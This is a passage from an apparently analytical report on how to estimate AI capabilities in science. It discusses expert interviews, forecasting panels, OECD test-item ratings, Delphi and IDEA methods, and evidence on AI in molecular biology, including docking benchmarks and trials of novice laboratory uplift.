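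Owen then described two tests under development. In one, an AI agent had to replace a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates the words in a text to each other, with one that needs less computation, then retrain the model and measure the result. In the other, it had to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Five of the eight experts thought that an agent able to do work like the first task would speed up AI research significantly, and six thought so about the second.

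One researcher, who had spent at least a month programming variants of the first task, said that "60% of my time would be automated". Another thought such an agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The two people do different work, so both answers can be true. A forecaster could use both by specifying which kind of researcher would benefit.

The five-year forecasts differed more. Two participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. But all eight agreed that automation would concentrate on tasks such as coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

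The two pessimists also doubted that solving the two tests would speed up research much. Owen infers that they may have expected about as much progress in AI capabilities as the others did, but disagreed about how useful those capabilities would be, which a survey asking only for dates would have missed. The pessimists might therefore be persuaded by a trial in which agents sped up whole projects, but not by better benchmark scores.

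The participants' views on which tasks would be easier to automate have proved more accurate than most of their timelines. Owen put monitoring training runs among the easier tasks, and by October 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 79% of such tasks without help. Yet six of the eight participants had mostly expected that, until 2029, AI would assist with significant tasks without fully automating any of them. OpenAI's figure covers only one company, but it suggests that the two more optimistic participants were closer on timing.

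Eight interviews are too few to tell how common an opinion is. Even if the eight people had been a random sample, five of them sharing an opinion would be compatible with anywhere from about 24% to 91% of all AI researchers holding it. The sample wasn't random, since some of them were contacts or referrals. Interviews are much better for finding out which views exist and why people hold them.

### A panel that answers every month

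The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks mainly the fourth question, and asks it of far more people. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years after the first three monthly rounds, or "waves". The panel has 339 experts:

- 76 computer scientists
- 76 people from the AI industry
- 68 economists
- 119 people who work on AI policy

For comparison, the institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people who made highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments on world politics, and about 1,400 members of the American public, whose answers it weights to match the national population. If experts and superforecasters disagree, the cause may be the experts' knowledge of AI or the superforecasters' skill at prediction, and the outcome can help show which was more useful. The public group's answers suggest what people without special knowledge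 expect, though many of its members had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research.

The questions are specific enough to check. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The median superforecaster expected 8%, and the public 12%. On questions that clearly concerned faster or slower AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference between experts and superforecasters in 69% of forecasts. When they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress.

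The expert groups gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concludes that economists are not systematically more sceptical than computer scientists and industry staff are not systematically more optimistic. This fits the suspicion that professional knowledge helps little with the fourth question. The similarity is weaker evidence about the effect of a financial stake, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies.

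Individuals within the groups disagreed much more. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. Quoting only the median hides this disagreement. The panel also collects written reasons (1.7 million words in the first three waves), which can help explain why forecasts differ.

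The institute plans to put many of its questions to the same people more than once, because each monthly wave covers new subjects and can't by itself show how opinions change. The repeated answers would show whether experts change their minds after a new model comes out. They would also help the institute identify whose forecasts have been most accurate.

For an estimate about one science, the panel's main weakness is that its experts mostly study AI, the economy or policy rather than working in the science being assessed. Some questions are also too broad to be useful to a laboratory. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. Because the scenario combines these predictions, a biologist who expects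 the faster research and the cancer cures but not the novels has no good way to express that view.

### Judging test questions one by one

Another way to make testimony specific is to show experts a test and ask which questions AI could answer. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes two rounds of this, using the organisation's test of adult literacy and numeracy. The test has 57 literacy questions, based on texts such as job advertisements and emails, and 56 numeracy questions, based on everyday calculations, charts and maps.

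In 2016, 11 computer scientists answered yes, no or maybe to whether AI could solve each test question. In 2021, a group of 11, six of them from the first group, gave their confidence as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The experts judged what a research team could build with existing techniques, one year and up to $1 million, and no AI system took the test. The OECD counted a question as solvable if most of the experts with a definite opinion said yes.

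| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions AI could answer, 2016 | 55% | 80% |
| Questions AI could answer, 2021–22 | 80% | 66% |
| Average size of the majority, 2021–22 | 78% | 62% |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority, 2021–22 | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |

The rise in literacy is plausible because developers introduced large pre-trained language models between the two rounds. But AI did not get worse at arithmetic, so the fall in numeracy is implausible. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* attributes the fall to disagreement among the experts, different interpretations of the task and possibly too much optimism in 2016.

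The main confusion was about how general the imagined system had to be. Experts who pictured a separate tool for each type of question gave high ratings, while those who pictured one system that could handle any similar problem gave low ones. One expert's average for numeracy fell from 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021, and he said he had assumed a more general system the second time. But among the six people who took part in both rounds, the majority judgement on numeracy rose. Changing the panel, or the system its members imagine, can therefore reverse a trend.

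The OECD's practice of counting majorities made the problem worse. If eight of 15 experts thought AI could answer every question and seven thought it could answer none, the rule would give AI a score of 100%, although only 53% of the votes were yes. If one of the eight changed their mind, the score would drop to zero. An estimate should report the split as well as the majority.

The OECD tried to clear up the confusion by recruiting four specialists in AI and mathematics, giving them more examples and asking them to describe a single system for the whole test. Their ratings still differed widely, but the discussion showed they agreed that AI could not yet do the whole test and probably would within a year. The ratings differed because three of them counted progress during the hypothetical year of preparation, while the fourth rated the techniques that existed that day. Because the field moves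 so fast, a question about what AI can do now needs to specify a date and a system.

The experts also predicted that AI would be able to solve both tests completely by 2026. This was probably right, or nearly right. By then, AI systems could do research-level mathematics and physics, which is far harder than working out a travel expense claim. It is less certain that they could answer all the picture questions. The lowest-rated question in the 2016 exercise asked how many bottles were in a photograph in which packaging hid many of them, and the best models of 2026 still made some mistakes on visual questions that most people find easy. Only running those models on the original questions could show whether the prediction was right.

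#### More experts or more discussion

For a third exercise, the OECD used 20 science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) compares 12 experienced participants, who met to discuss their ratings, with a larger group who answered alone. The organisers invited more than 180 people to the larger group, but only 33 took part.

| Difficulty of the questions | Confidence of the 12 who met | Confidence of the 33 who answered alone |
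|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% |
| Medium | 62% | 53% |
| Hard | 56% | 45% |

Both groups put the tasks in the same order of difficulty, so a survey without a meeting may be enough to rank them. Their average confidence levels differed by up to 11 points. Because these percentages measure confidence, they can't be compared directly with the shares of solvable questions in the earlier exercises.

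After these studies, the OECD decided to combine expert judgement with direct tests of AI. In *Putting AI to the test*, OECD researchers gave PISA questions to GPT models and compared their results with students' results. Direct testing is the better method whenever a test and a suitable system exist. Expert ratings are still useful for tasks that nobody can yet turn into a test, provided the raters agree on what they are rating.

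### Delphi and IDEA

The OECD adapted its procedure from the Delphi method, which is meant to let experts learn from each other without giving in to the most forceful person. Each expert answers the question privately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the group reaches a consensus, though in practice a facilitator may also stop when the answers no longer change.

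The OECD allowed more contact than a classical Delphi study. Its experts could email each other while rating the questions, and ten days later they met online for four hours. The organisers wanted this contact because only one expert might know of a system that could do a particular task. The discussion explained the experts' disagreement very well, but none of the 11 revised their ratings afterwards, although all of them could.

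The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", also combines private answers with discussion, but does not aim for consensus. It has four steps:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the chance that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The experts discuss the evidence, the wording of the question and the reasons for high and low answers.
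3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by taking a simple average.

Before averaging the ranges, the facilitator adjusts them to the same level of confidence. For a common level of 80%, the lower limit becomes

adjusted low = best − (best − low) × 80 / stated confidence

Suppose an expert's best estimate is 70 and she is 50% confident that the answer lies between 60 and some upper limit. Her adjusted lower limit for 80% confidence is 70 − 10 × 80/50, or 54. The upper limit moves up in the same way. This correction is rough and can produce impossible values, such as a success rate above 100%, which the facilitator has to cut off.

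In this invented example, five biologists estimate how many of 100 unpublished datasets today's best AI system would analyse well enough for them to use the result without redoing the analysis. The brackets show their 80% ranges.

| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 (75–95) | 75 (60–85) |
| B | 70 (50–85) | 70 (50–85) |
| C | 60 (40–80) | 65 (45–80) |
| D | 40 (20–60) | 55 (35–75) |
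| E | 20 (5–40) | 50 (25–70) |
| Average | 55 (38–72) | 63 (43–79) |

During the discussion, A realises that he had counted analyses that needed a correction first, and E learns that the system she tried in 2025 is much weaker than the current one. Both have good reasons to change their answers. D moves up by 15 without giving a reason, and may be following the group. If D had stayed at 40, the final average would have been 60 instead of 63, which is a small difference, but a change like this could matter much more in a group of three.

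The five experts' best estimates were 65 points apart before the discussion and 25 points apart afterwards. This is good evidence that they now understand the question in the same way, but much weaker evidence that 63 is correct, since they may all have read the same enthusiastic paper. The facilitator should keep both sets of answers and the reasons for each change, so that a later reader can tell whether new information or social pressure caused it.

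Delphi suits groups that can't meet or whose junior members would hesitate to contradict a famous professor. IDEA seems better for estimating AI capabilities, because much of the disagreement comes from different definitions and software versions, which people can sort out quickly in conversation. Neither method can make up for a group in which nobody has used a current system.

### How testimony goes wrong

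Careful testimony can go out of date quickly, as Terence Tao's comparison of an AI model to a mediocre graduate student did. One of Owen's participants doubted that AI could design efficient code for graphics chips, partly because "in GPT-4 the reasoning seems a little bit too shallow". Owen published this in August 2024, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the following month. The remark was a reasonable description of GPT-4 but a poor basis for a five-year forecast. An interviewer can reduce this problem by having the expert spend an hour before the interview trying a current system on a problem the expert has recently solved.

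A forecaster's interest in promoting AI is harder to correct for. The Forecasting Research Institute compares its panel with the heads of AI companies, who have a reason to promote AI because they need investors, customers and staff. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", while the panel's median forecasts were much more cautious. But a financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, and people who run AI companies also see models before they are released. The panel was far too cautious about the FrontierMath benchmark, which only 23% of its experts expected AI to saturate by the end of 2030.

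An interviewer can account for an expert's self-interest by asking for a claim about a particular task and the evidence behind it, rather than subtracting a fixed amount. Admissions against the speaker's interest, such as OpenAI's report of a low success rate for serving code, deserve extra weight.

People may also defend work they are proud of, or that pays their salary. One of Owen's participants argued that researchers have to write experimental code themselves, because making each decision helps them understand the results and find mistakes later. This could be a real obstacle to automation, or the participant may simply be attached to programming. Owen's other interviews help to test the argument, though only partly, because senior researchers described doing less engineering as they began managing others. If they can still interpret results from code that a student wrote, perhaps they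 could do the same with an AI agent's code. But the student understands the code and can answer questions about it, and another participant found that AI systems explained their code less well than people do. The objection therefore has some force, but less than it first seems.

In any field, a good way to examine experts' claims about what their work requires is to ask what they already delegate. If a biologist says that judgement at the microscope can't be taught but leaves most of the microscope work to a new student, the delegation is probably more reliable evidence than the statement.

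The person who writes up the interviews can introduce errors too. With eight long transcripts, a writer can easily find a striking sentence to support almost any conclusion. Owen guards against this by printing the number of participants who held a view next to the quotation illustrating it. Readers can then see that the most optimistic forecast came from two of the eight participants.

Conditions and doubts also tend to disappear when others repeat a result. The foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) states that the first literacy exercise showed that "AI outperformed the majority of humans on basic information processing tasks". In that exercise, 11 experts gave their opinions about systems that a team might build with a year's work and $1 million. The statement may have been a fair guess about what was possible, but no AI had outperformed anyone on the test.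 A qualitative estimate should therefore use wording that fits the evidence, such as "experts judged" or "the system answered", whenever it cites a result.

### Can AI models stand in for experts?

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models predict scientific advances. Models are an appealing source of forecasts because they cost little to consult, were trained on more papers than any scientist has read and have no career to protect. The study turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight disciplines, into more than 17,000 questions for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

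Some questions asked whether a result would appear by a certain date. Others asked which of four methods would make it possible, how to achieve it, or when it would be published. For the yes-or-no questions, Wu and colleagues used real results and altered versions of them. In one real result, certain drugs strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without adding to the dangerous side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that no method would show this by December 2025. It then answered yes to an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief, so it was wrong both times. Asked for a date, it chose November 2029, nearly four years too late.

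On results published after their training data ended, the models scored between 45% and 53% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 49%. Always answering no would have been right 57% of the time, but this comparison is only approximate because Wu and colleagues adjusted the models' scores for a bias towards one answer. The models did much better at choosing the method. GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months depending on the model.

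These results are a strong reason not to use a model's yes or no as an expert forecast, but weaker evidence that human experts would do better. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on results from before its training cutoff, when many of the papers were already public. Part of the difficulty may therefore be telling a specific finding from a close variant, which a good scientist might also find hard. A fair comparison would require experts to answer the same questions. The models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026, and their scores improved when Wu and colleagues let them search for information from before the cutoff.

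A model could still help in the first step of an IDEA exercise by listing possible approaches and obstacles for the experts to consider before they give their estimates, since models are fairly good at recognising a plausible method. The model's own estimate should not be counted with the experts' estimates. Ten answers from the same model would not be equivalent to a panel of ten experts, because they would all come from the same training and share many of the same mistakes.

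Models are least able to replace experts on the first two of the four questions. A model can summarise what scientists have published about their work, but scientists rarely publish details such as the spreadsheet they use to schedule training jobs or the days they lost to a faulty cluster. A model also has no record of what happened when a biologist gave an AI agent her own data last week, unless she has written it down.

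## Combining the evidence into one statement

A task on the list may now have a benchmark score, a record of use and several expert opinions, and these will often disagree. Averaging them rarely helps. If an AI system correctly answers 90% of written questions about a laboratory method, and 5% of the beginners who consult it get the method to work, the average of 47.5% describes neither result.

It is better to compare the sources task by task, because some that seem to disagree are about different tasks. Answering a question about an experiment is a different task from carrying it out, so a high score on one and poor results on the other can both be accurate. If sources on the same task still disagree, the forecaster should check whether they cover different systems, people or outcomes. METR's two experiments with programmers, for example, used AI tools from different periods.

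The forecaster then decides which source most closely matches the claim in task, system, users and outcome. A trial with beginners, for example, is weak evidence about experienced biologists. Even a closely matched trial may be worth less than last month's benchmark if it is two years old. Finally, the forecaster writes the claim, along with their confidence in it and the main reason for doubt.

### Triangulation

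Triangulation, a term researchers borrowed from surveying, means checking a conclusion with several kinds of evidence. The check works only if the sources would go wrong for different reasons. Sources that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong, as two thermometers hanging in the sun will both read too high.

Benchmarks, records of use and testimony usually have different weaknesses. Leaked questions, for example, can raise a benchmark score but not the accuracy of a hurricane forecast. Errors with different causes can still bias estimates in the same direction. A benchmark score may be too high because the questions are tidy, and scientists' reports of time saved may be too high because people misjudge how long the work would have taken. If both suggest that AI is very useful, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement is more convincing when it includes a source that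 probably underestimates AI's usefulness, such as METR's second experiment, which pointed to a benefit even though many AI enthusiasts had stayed away.

### Double counting

Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance that an AI system can do a certain task reliably. The odds are then 1 to 3. A good benchmark score comes in, and the forecaster judges that such a score is three times as likely if the system is reliable as if it isn't. This triples the odds. Experts in the field are also optimistic, and their optimism would triple the odds if it were the only evidence. The combined effect is

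new odds = old odds × factor from the benchmark × extra factor from the experts

The extra factor depends on what the experts knew that the benchmark had not already shown.

| Basis of the experts' opinion | Extra factor | Total factor | The 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own work with the system | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| Partly their own work, partly the benchmark | 1.5 | 4.5 | 60% |
| Only the benchmark | about 1 | about 3 | about 50% |

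Treating the experts as independent when they had only read the benchmark results would therefore turn an even chance into a fairly confident yes. This mistake is easy to make. According to METR (2026), most experts had inferred from benchmark results that AI would help beginners in a biology laboratory more than it did in a trial. Anyone who had counted the benchmarks and those experts as two sources would have been even more confident in an overestimate.

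Several benchmarks can provide little more evidence than one, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. A forecaster can reduce double counting by collecting experts' estimates before showing them any scores, and by asking each expert what they have observed firsthand.

### Graded claims in *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that scientists in 2030 will "at minimum" have AI assistants like the ones programmers had in 2025. It considers it likely that these assistants will "at minimum" raise productivity by 10% to 20%, and says the effects could be larger.

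The order is useful because a reader can doubt the productivity figure and still accept that scientists will get the assistants. The phrase "at minimum" also suits Epoch AI's method, which extends trends only for tasks where AI is already improving.

Epoch AI's minimum should be a single number, because it is unclear whether a gain of 12% would meet a minimum of "10–20%". The last claim is supposedly the least certain, but a statement that effects "could" be larger is almost impossible to get wrong. It is the least certain only if it means that effects will be larger. A minimum is also of little use to readers who have to prepare for rapid progress, such as a university deciding how many data analysts to train. Epoch AI could have helped them by adding a best guess and a level that would surprise it.

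### What the ticks and crosses hide

Epoch AI also rates each field on four possible obstacles to using AI. A tick means the obstacle is manageable or will not block adoption, and a cross means it could prevent adoption. Double symbols mean Epoch AI is more confident in the rating.

| Field | Reliability | Fitting into the workflow | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ |
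| Mathematics | ✓ | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Biology: predicting molecules | ✘✘ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✘✘ |
| Biology: desk research | ✘ | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Weather prediction | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The table makes it easy to see that Epoch AI expected fewer obstacles in software than in biology. But readers will probably think two crosses mean a worse problem than one, when the second cross only means a more confident judgement. Adding up the symbols would also be a mistake, because a single obstacle can stop adoption.

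The reliability column combines how often a system is wrong, how easily someone can notice the mistake, and how much harm it does. Software gets two ticks because programmers can check code quickly and errors usually do little harm, not because AI rarely makes them. In 2025, Epoch AI itself considered coding systems unreliable. A hospital that can't tolerate mistakes in its software would need a different rating.

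The cost column is inconsistent. Epoch AI notes that the systems for both molecule prediction and weather are cheap to run, but that reorganising the work around them could be costly or is hard to price. Yet the column gives one of them two ticks and the other only one.

Each row also covers many tasks. The molecule prediction row has four crosses, even though it includes AlphaFold, probably the most successful use of AI in biology so far. The crosses make more sense for harder problems in the same row, such as predicting whether two arbitrary proteins interact. Epoch AI could have avoided this by rating tasks instead of fields, and by dating each rating and citing the evidence for it.

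### Words for confidence

Epoch AI does not define "almost certain" or "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a well-developed system for such words. Its authors describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these determine their confidence, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Separately, they use fixed terms for the probability that something is true:

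| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability someone gives is different from their confidence in it. Someone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A forecaster might also give an AI system a 50% chance of passing a new test, simply because nobody has tried it. New evidence could quickly move the forecaster's estimate to 10% or 90%, but not the estimate for the coin.

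The IPCC generally gives probabilities only for findings in which it has high confidence. Few claims about AI would meet that standard, since the systems change faster than researchers can study them. It seems better to give a probability anyway and state the low confidence next to it. The forecaster should also count agreement between sources only when the sources are independent.

Printing the percentages beside the words helps, because other organisations define the words differently. American intelligence agencies, for example, use "likely" for 55% to 80%. Claims about AI often involve a second percentage. On the IPCC's scale, "AI will likely answer 80% of the questions" means there is at least a 66% chance that the success rate will reach 80%.

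### Molecular biology, where the sources conflict

In molecular biology, AI systems have beaten specialists on written tests but made little measurable difference to beginners in a laboratory. Experts underestimated AI in one study and overestimated it in another. Much of this conflict disappears when we consider each task separately.

#### Docking

Docking means predicting how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. On the docking benchmark PoseBusters, a prediction counts as correct if it is physically possible and its atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. In 2025, Epoch AI expected AI to solve PoseBusters within a few years. A month later, Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) reported in *Pearl* that a system from their company, Genesis Molecular AI, scored 84.7%. AlphaFold 3 had scored 60.4%.

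The two scores are not comparable. Pearl got credit if any of five attempts was correct, while AlphaFold 3 was scored on one answer it selected from 25. When Dobles and colleagues picked one of Pearl's attempts at random, its advantage over AlphaFold 3 shrank from 40% to 8%, which implies a score of about 65% for Pearl. A chemist who doesn't know the right answer can't pick the best of five attempts, so 65% is closer to what she would get.

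She would do better if the system could tell which of its attempts was best. *Pyrite* (2026), a benchmark for this choice, suggests that it is still difficult. Three public models were barely better than chance at ranking their own answers by confidence. Pearl and AlphaFold 3 were not among the three and may be better at it, but the result is a good reason to distrust any docking score that credits the best of several attempts.

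Another doubt is whether these systems work on molecules unlike those in their training data. Isomorphic Labs (2026), Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, reports that its new system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar structures in a public benchmark. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called the system "a major advance" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, and said handling unfamiliar molecules was "the really hard problem".

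Isomorphic Labs is keeping the system and its methods private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Outsiders also disagree about whether private data from drug companies explains the gain. Doubling can mean going from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%, and the difference would matter greatly to a chemist. Both companies tested their own systems and want to impress drug makers, so their results could be too favourable for the same reason. Still, both used public benchmarks, and Dobles and colleagues trained Pearl only on structures from before the test period. Docking has very probably improved a lot since AlphaFold 3.

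#### Arbitrary pairs of proteins

A docking benchmark starts with molecules that scientists already know fit together, so it doesn't test whether AI can predict if two arbitrary proteins interact at all. Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI systems produced many false positives on that task. It cited an informal trial from 2024 in which AI could not predict interactions for arbitrary targets in a single round. Epoch AI thought it plausible that such interactions would be fairly predictable by 2030, but called this projection highly uncertain.

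A hypothetical example shows why false positives are such a problem. Humans have roughly 20,000 kinds of protein, which gives about 200 million possible pairs. Suppose one pair in a thousand really interacts, and an AI system detects 90% of those pairs while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. It would find 180,000 real interactions along with about two million false ones. Only about 8% of its positive results would be right, and a laboratory would have to test them all to find out which.

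The 2026 advances in docking do not settle this question. Isomorphic Labs also reports large gains in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, but those gains again concern the structure of pairs that do bind. Better structures should help to tell real partners from false ones, but nobody can work out how much from the structure scores alone.

#### Written questions about experiments

Epoch AI expected AI to solve benchmarks of open-ended biology questions by 2030, with large uncertainty. Experts were more cautious about a similar task. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters when AI would match the best of five virologist teams on a test of finding faults in experiments.

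Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. METR reports that the same model outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. The experts surveyed knew far more about biology than most people, but most of them failed to foresee how fast language models would improve.

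Beginners can also use AI to answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet on computer-based biology problems. The group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the beginners with AI also outperformed experts who had only the internet.

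#### The trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

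So few people finished that the trial can't rule out an effect of AI. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial would have needed about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all the tasks, after seeing the data. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. On the IPCC's scale, that makes some benefit "likely". People with AI also got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because the same people took part in every step and anyone who got stuck early also missed the later ones.

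During the trial, the beginners without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it helped less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

#### Experts who expected too much

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of the trial's results before anyone knew them. The table shows median predictions of how many beginners would finish the core tasks.

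| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 participants, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual percentages, and virologists were furthest off. But the virologists expected AI to make the smallest relative difference, with a ratio close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated. The forecast ratios are only a rough guide because they compare medians. The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many beginners would succeed with or without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. The groups were small, so this is only suggestive.

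Biology experts underestimated how soon a model would answer their questions, then overestimated how many beginners would finish the laboratory work. It would therefore be wrong to correct their forecasts by assuming that they always underestimate AI. Doing so for the trial would have raised their predictions and made them less accurate.

#### Why the tests and the trial differ

The intervals for Zhang's result and for Hong and colleagues' result do not overlap, but the gap between them is small. Several explanations for the difference are plausible, and they lead to different predictions for newer AI.

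Laboratory work may depend on hands-on skills that written advice can't teach. If this is the main obstacle, better models will help beginners only slowly. Or beginners may not know how to get good advice from a model. Zhang found that AI alone often did better than beginners using it, and METR notes that 40% of the people with AI in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped. Practice and better software could solve this problem without better models.

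The models may also have given bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat records and notebooks for one task. The task began with a choice of materials and method, which people could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and method.

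Success at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Bad choices at the computer, often made on the advice of AI, explain a large part of the failures. But 17 of the 29 people with a correct plan also failed, so lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work.

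Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. The trial is still the most direct evidence about beginners using the AI of mid-2025, but it probably understates how much current models could help them. METR's author, who helped run the trial, points out that AI companies released four new leading models during it.

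#### Benchmarks in 2026

Some older benchmarks no longer measure AI's abilities in biology well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a score of about 17% on BixBench, the benchmark of complete data analyses on which Epoch AI saw no clear progress in 2025. The best agents have since come close to saturating it, so the 17% applies to an earlier generation of systems.

Newer tests are closer to daily laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's reason was that earlier benchmarks relied on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures biologists usually face.

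*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether agents can decide which experiment to do next. It took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave each agent only what the scientists had known at the time, and compared the agent's choice with theirs. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, but they rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge.

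The scores may understate the agents' judgement. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that proved trivial for an agent, and agents lost marks for sensible experiments that the laboratory had not chosen. A second biologist with the same records might also have disagreed with the original decision. A weakness in judgement is still plausible, because Chandra and colleagues, working in a different field with different methods, noticed that agents had poor taste in physics problems.

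Choosing which candidates to test matters more in biology than in mathematics. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a mathematical AI system can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and check them at almost no cost. Each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A system that is right once in a hundred attempts can be very useful to a mathematician with an automatic checker but of little use to a laboratory that can afford only five experiments.

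#### The resulting statement

This statement describes molecular biology in December 2026, except in the last row. It uses the IPCC's terms, and the probabilities are judgements based on the evidence above, not calculated.

| Claim | Probability | Confidence and main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| On public docking tests, the best systems find an accurate structure in at least 80% of cases if they have five attempts | Very likely (90–100%) | High; companies tested their own systems |
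| A publicly available system does as well with a single answer | Unlikely (0–33%) | Medium; ranking may have improved in systems that *Pyrite* did not cover |
| AI can predict whether two arbitrary proteins interact well enough to replace the experiment | Unlikely (0–33%) | Low; the direct evidence is from 2024 and 2025 |
| The best models answer written questions about faulty virology experiments better than most virologists | Virtually certain (99–100%) | High; other areas of biology may differ |
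| The best models at least double a beginner's chance of finishing several weeks of laboratory work | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Low; the only large trial used models from 2025 |
| An agent chooses the next experiment well enough for a biologist to follow its choice without checking | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Medium; the main test has 20 tasks and no comparison with a second biologist |
| By the end of 2027, an agent meets at least 80% of the criteria in LabBench | More likely than not (over 50%) | Low; there is no trend to extend yet |

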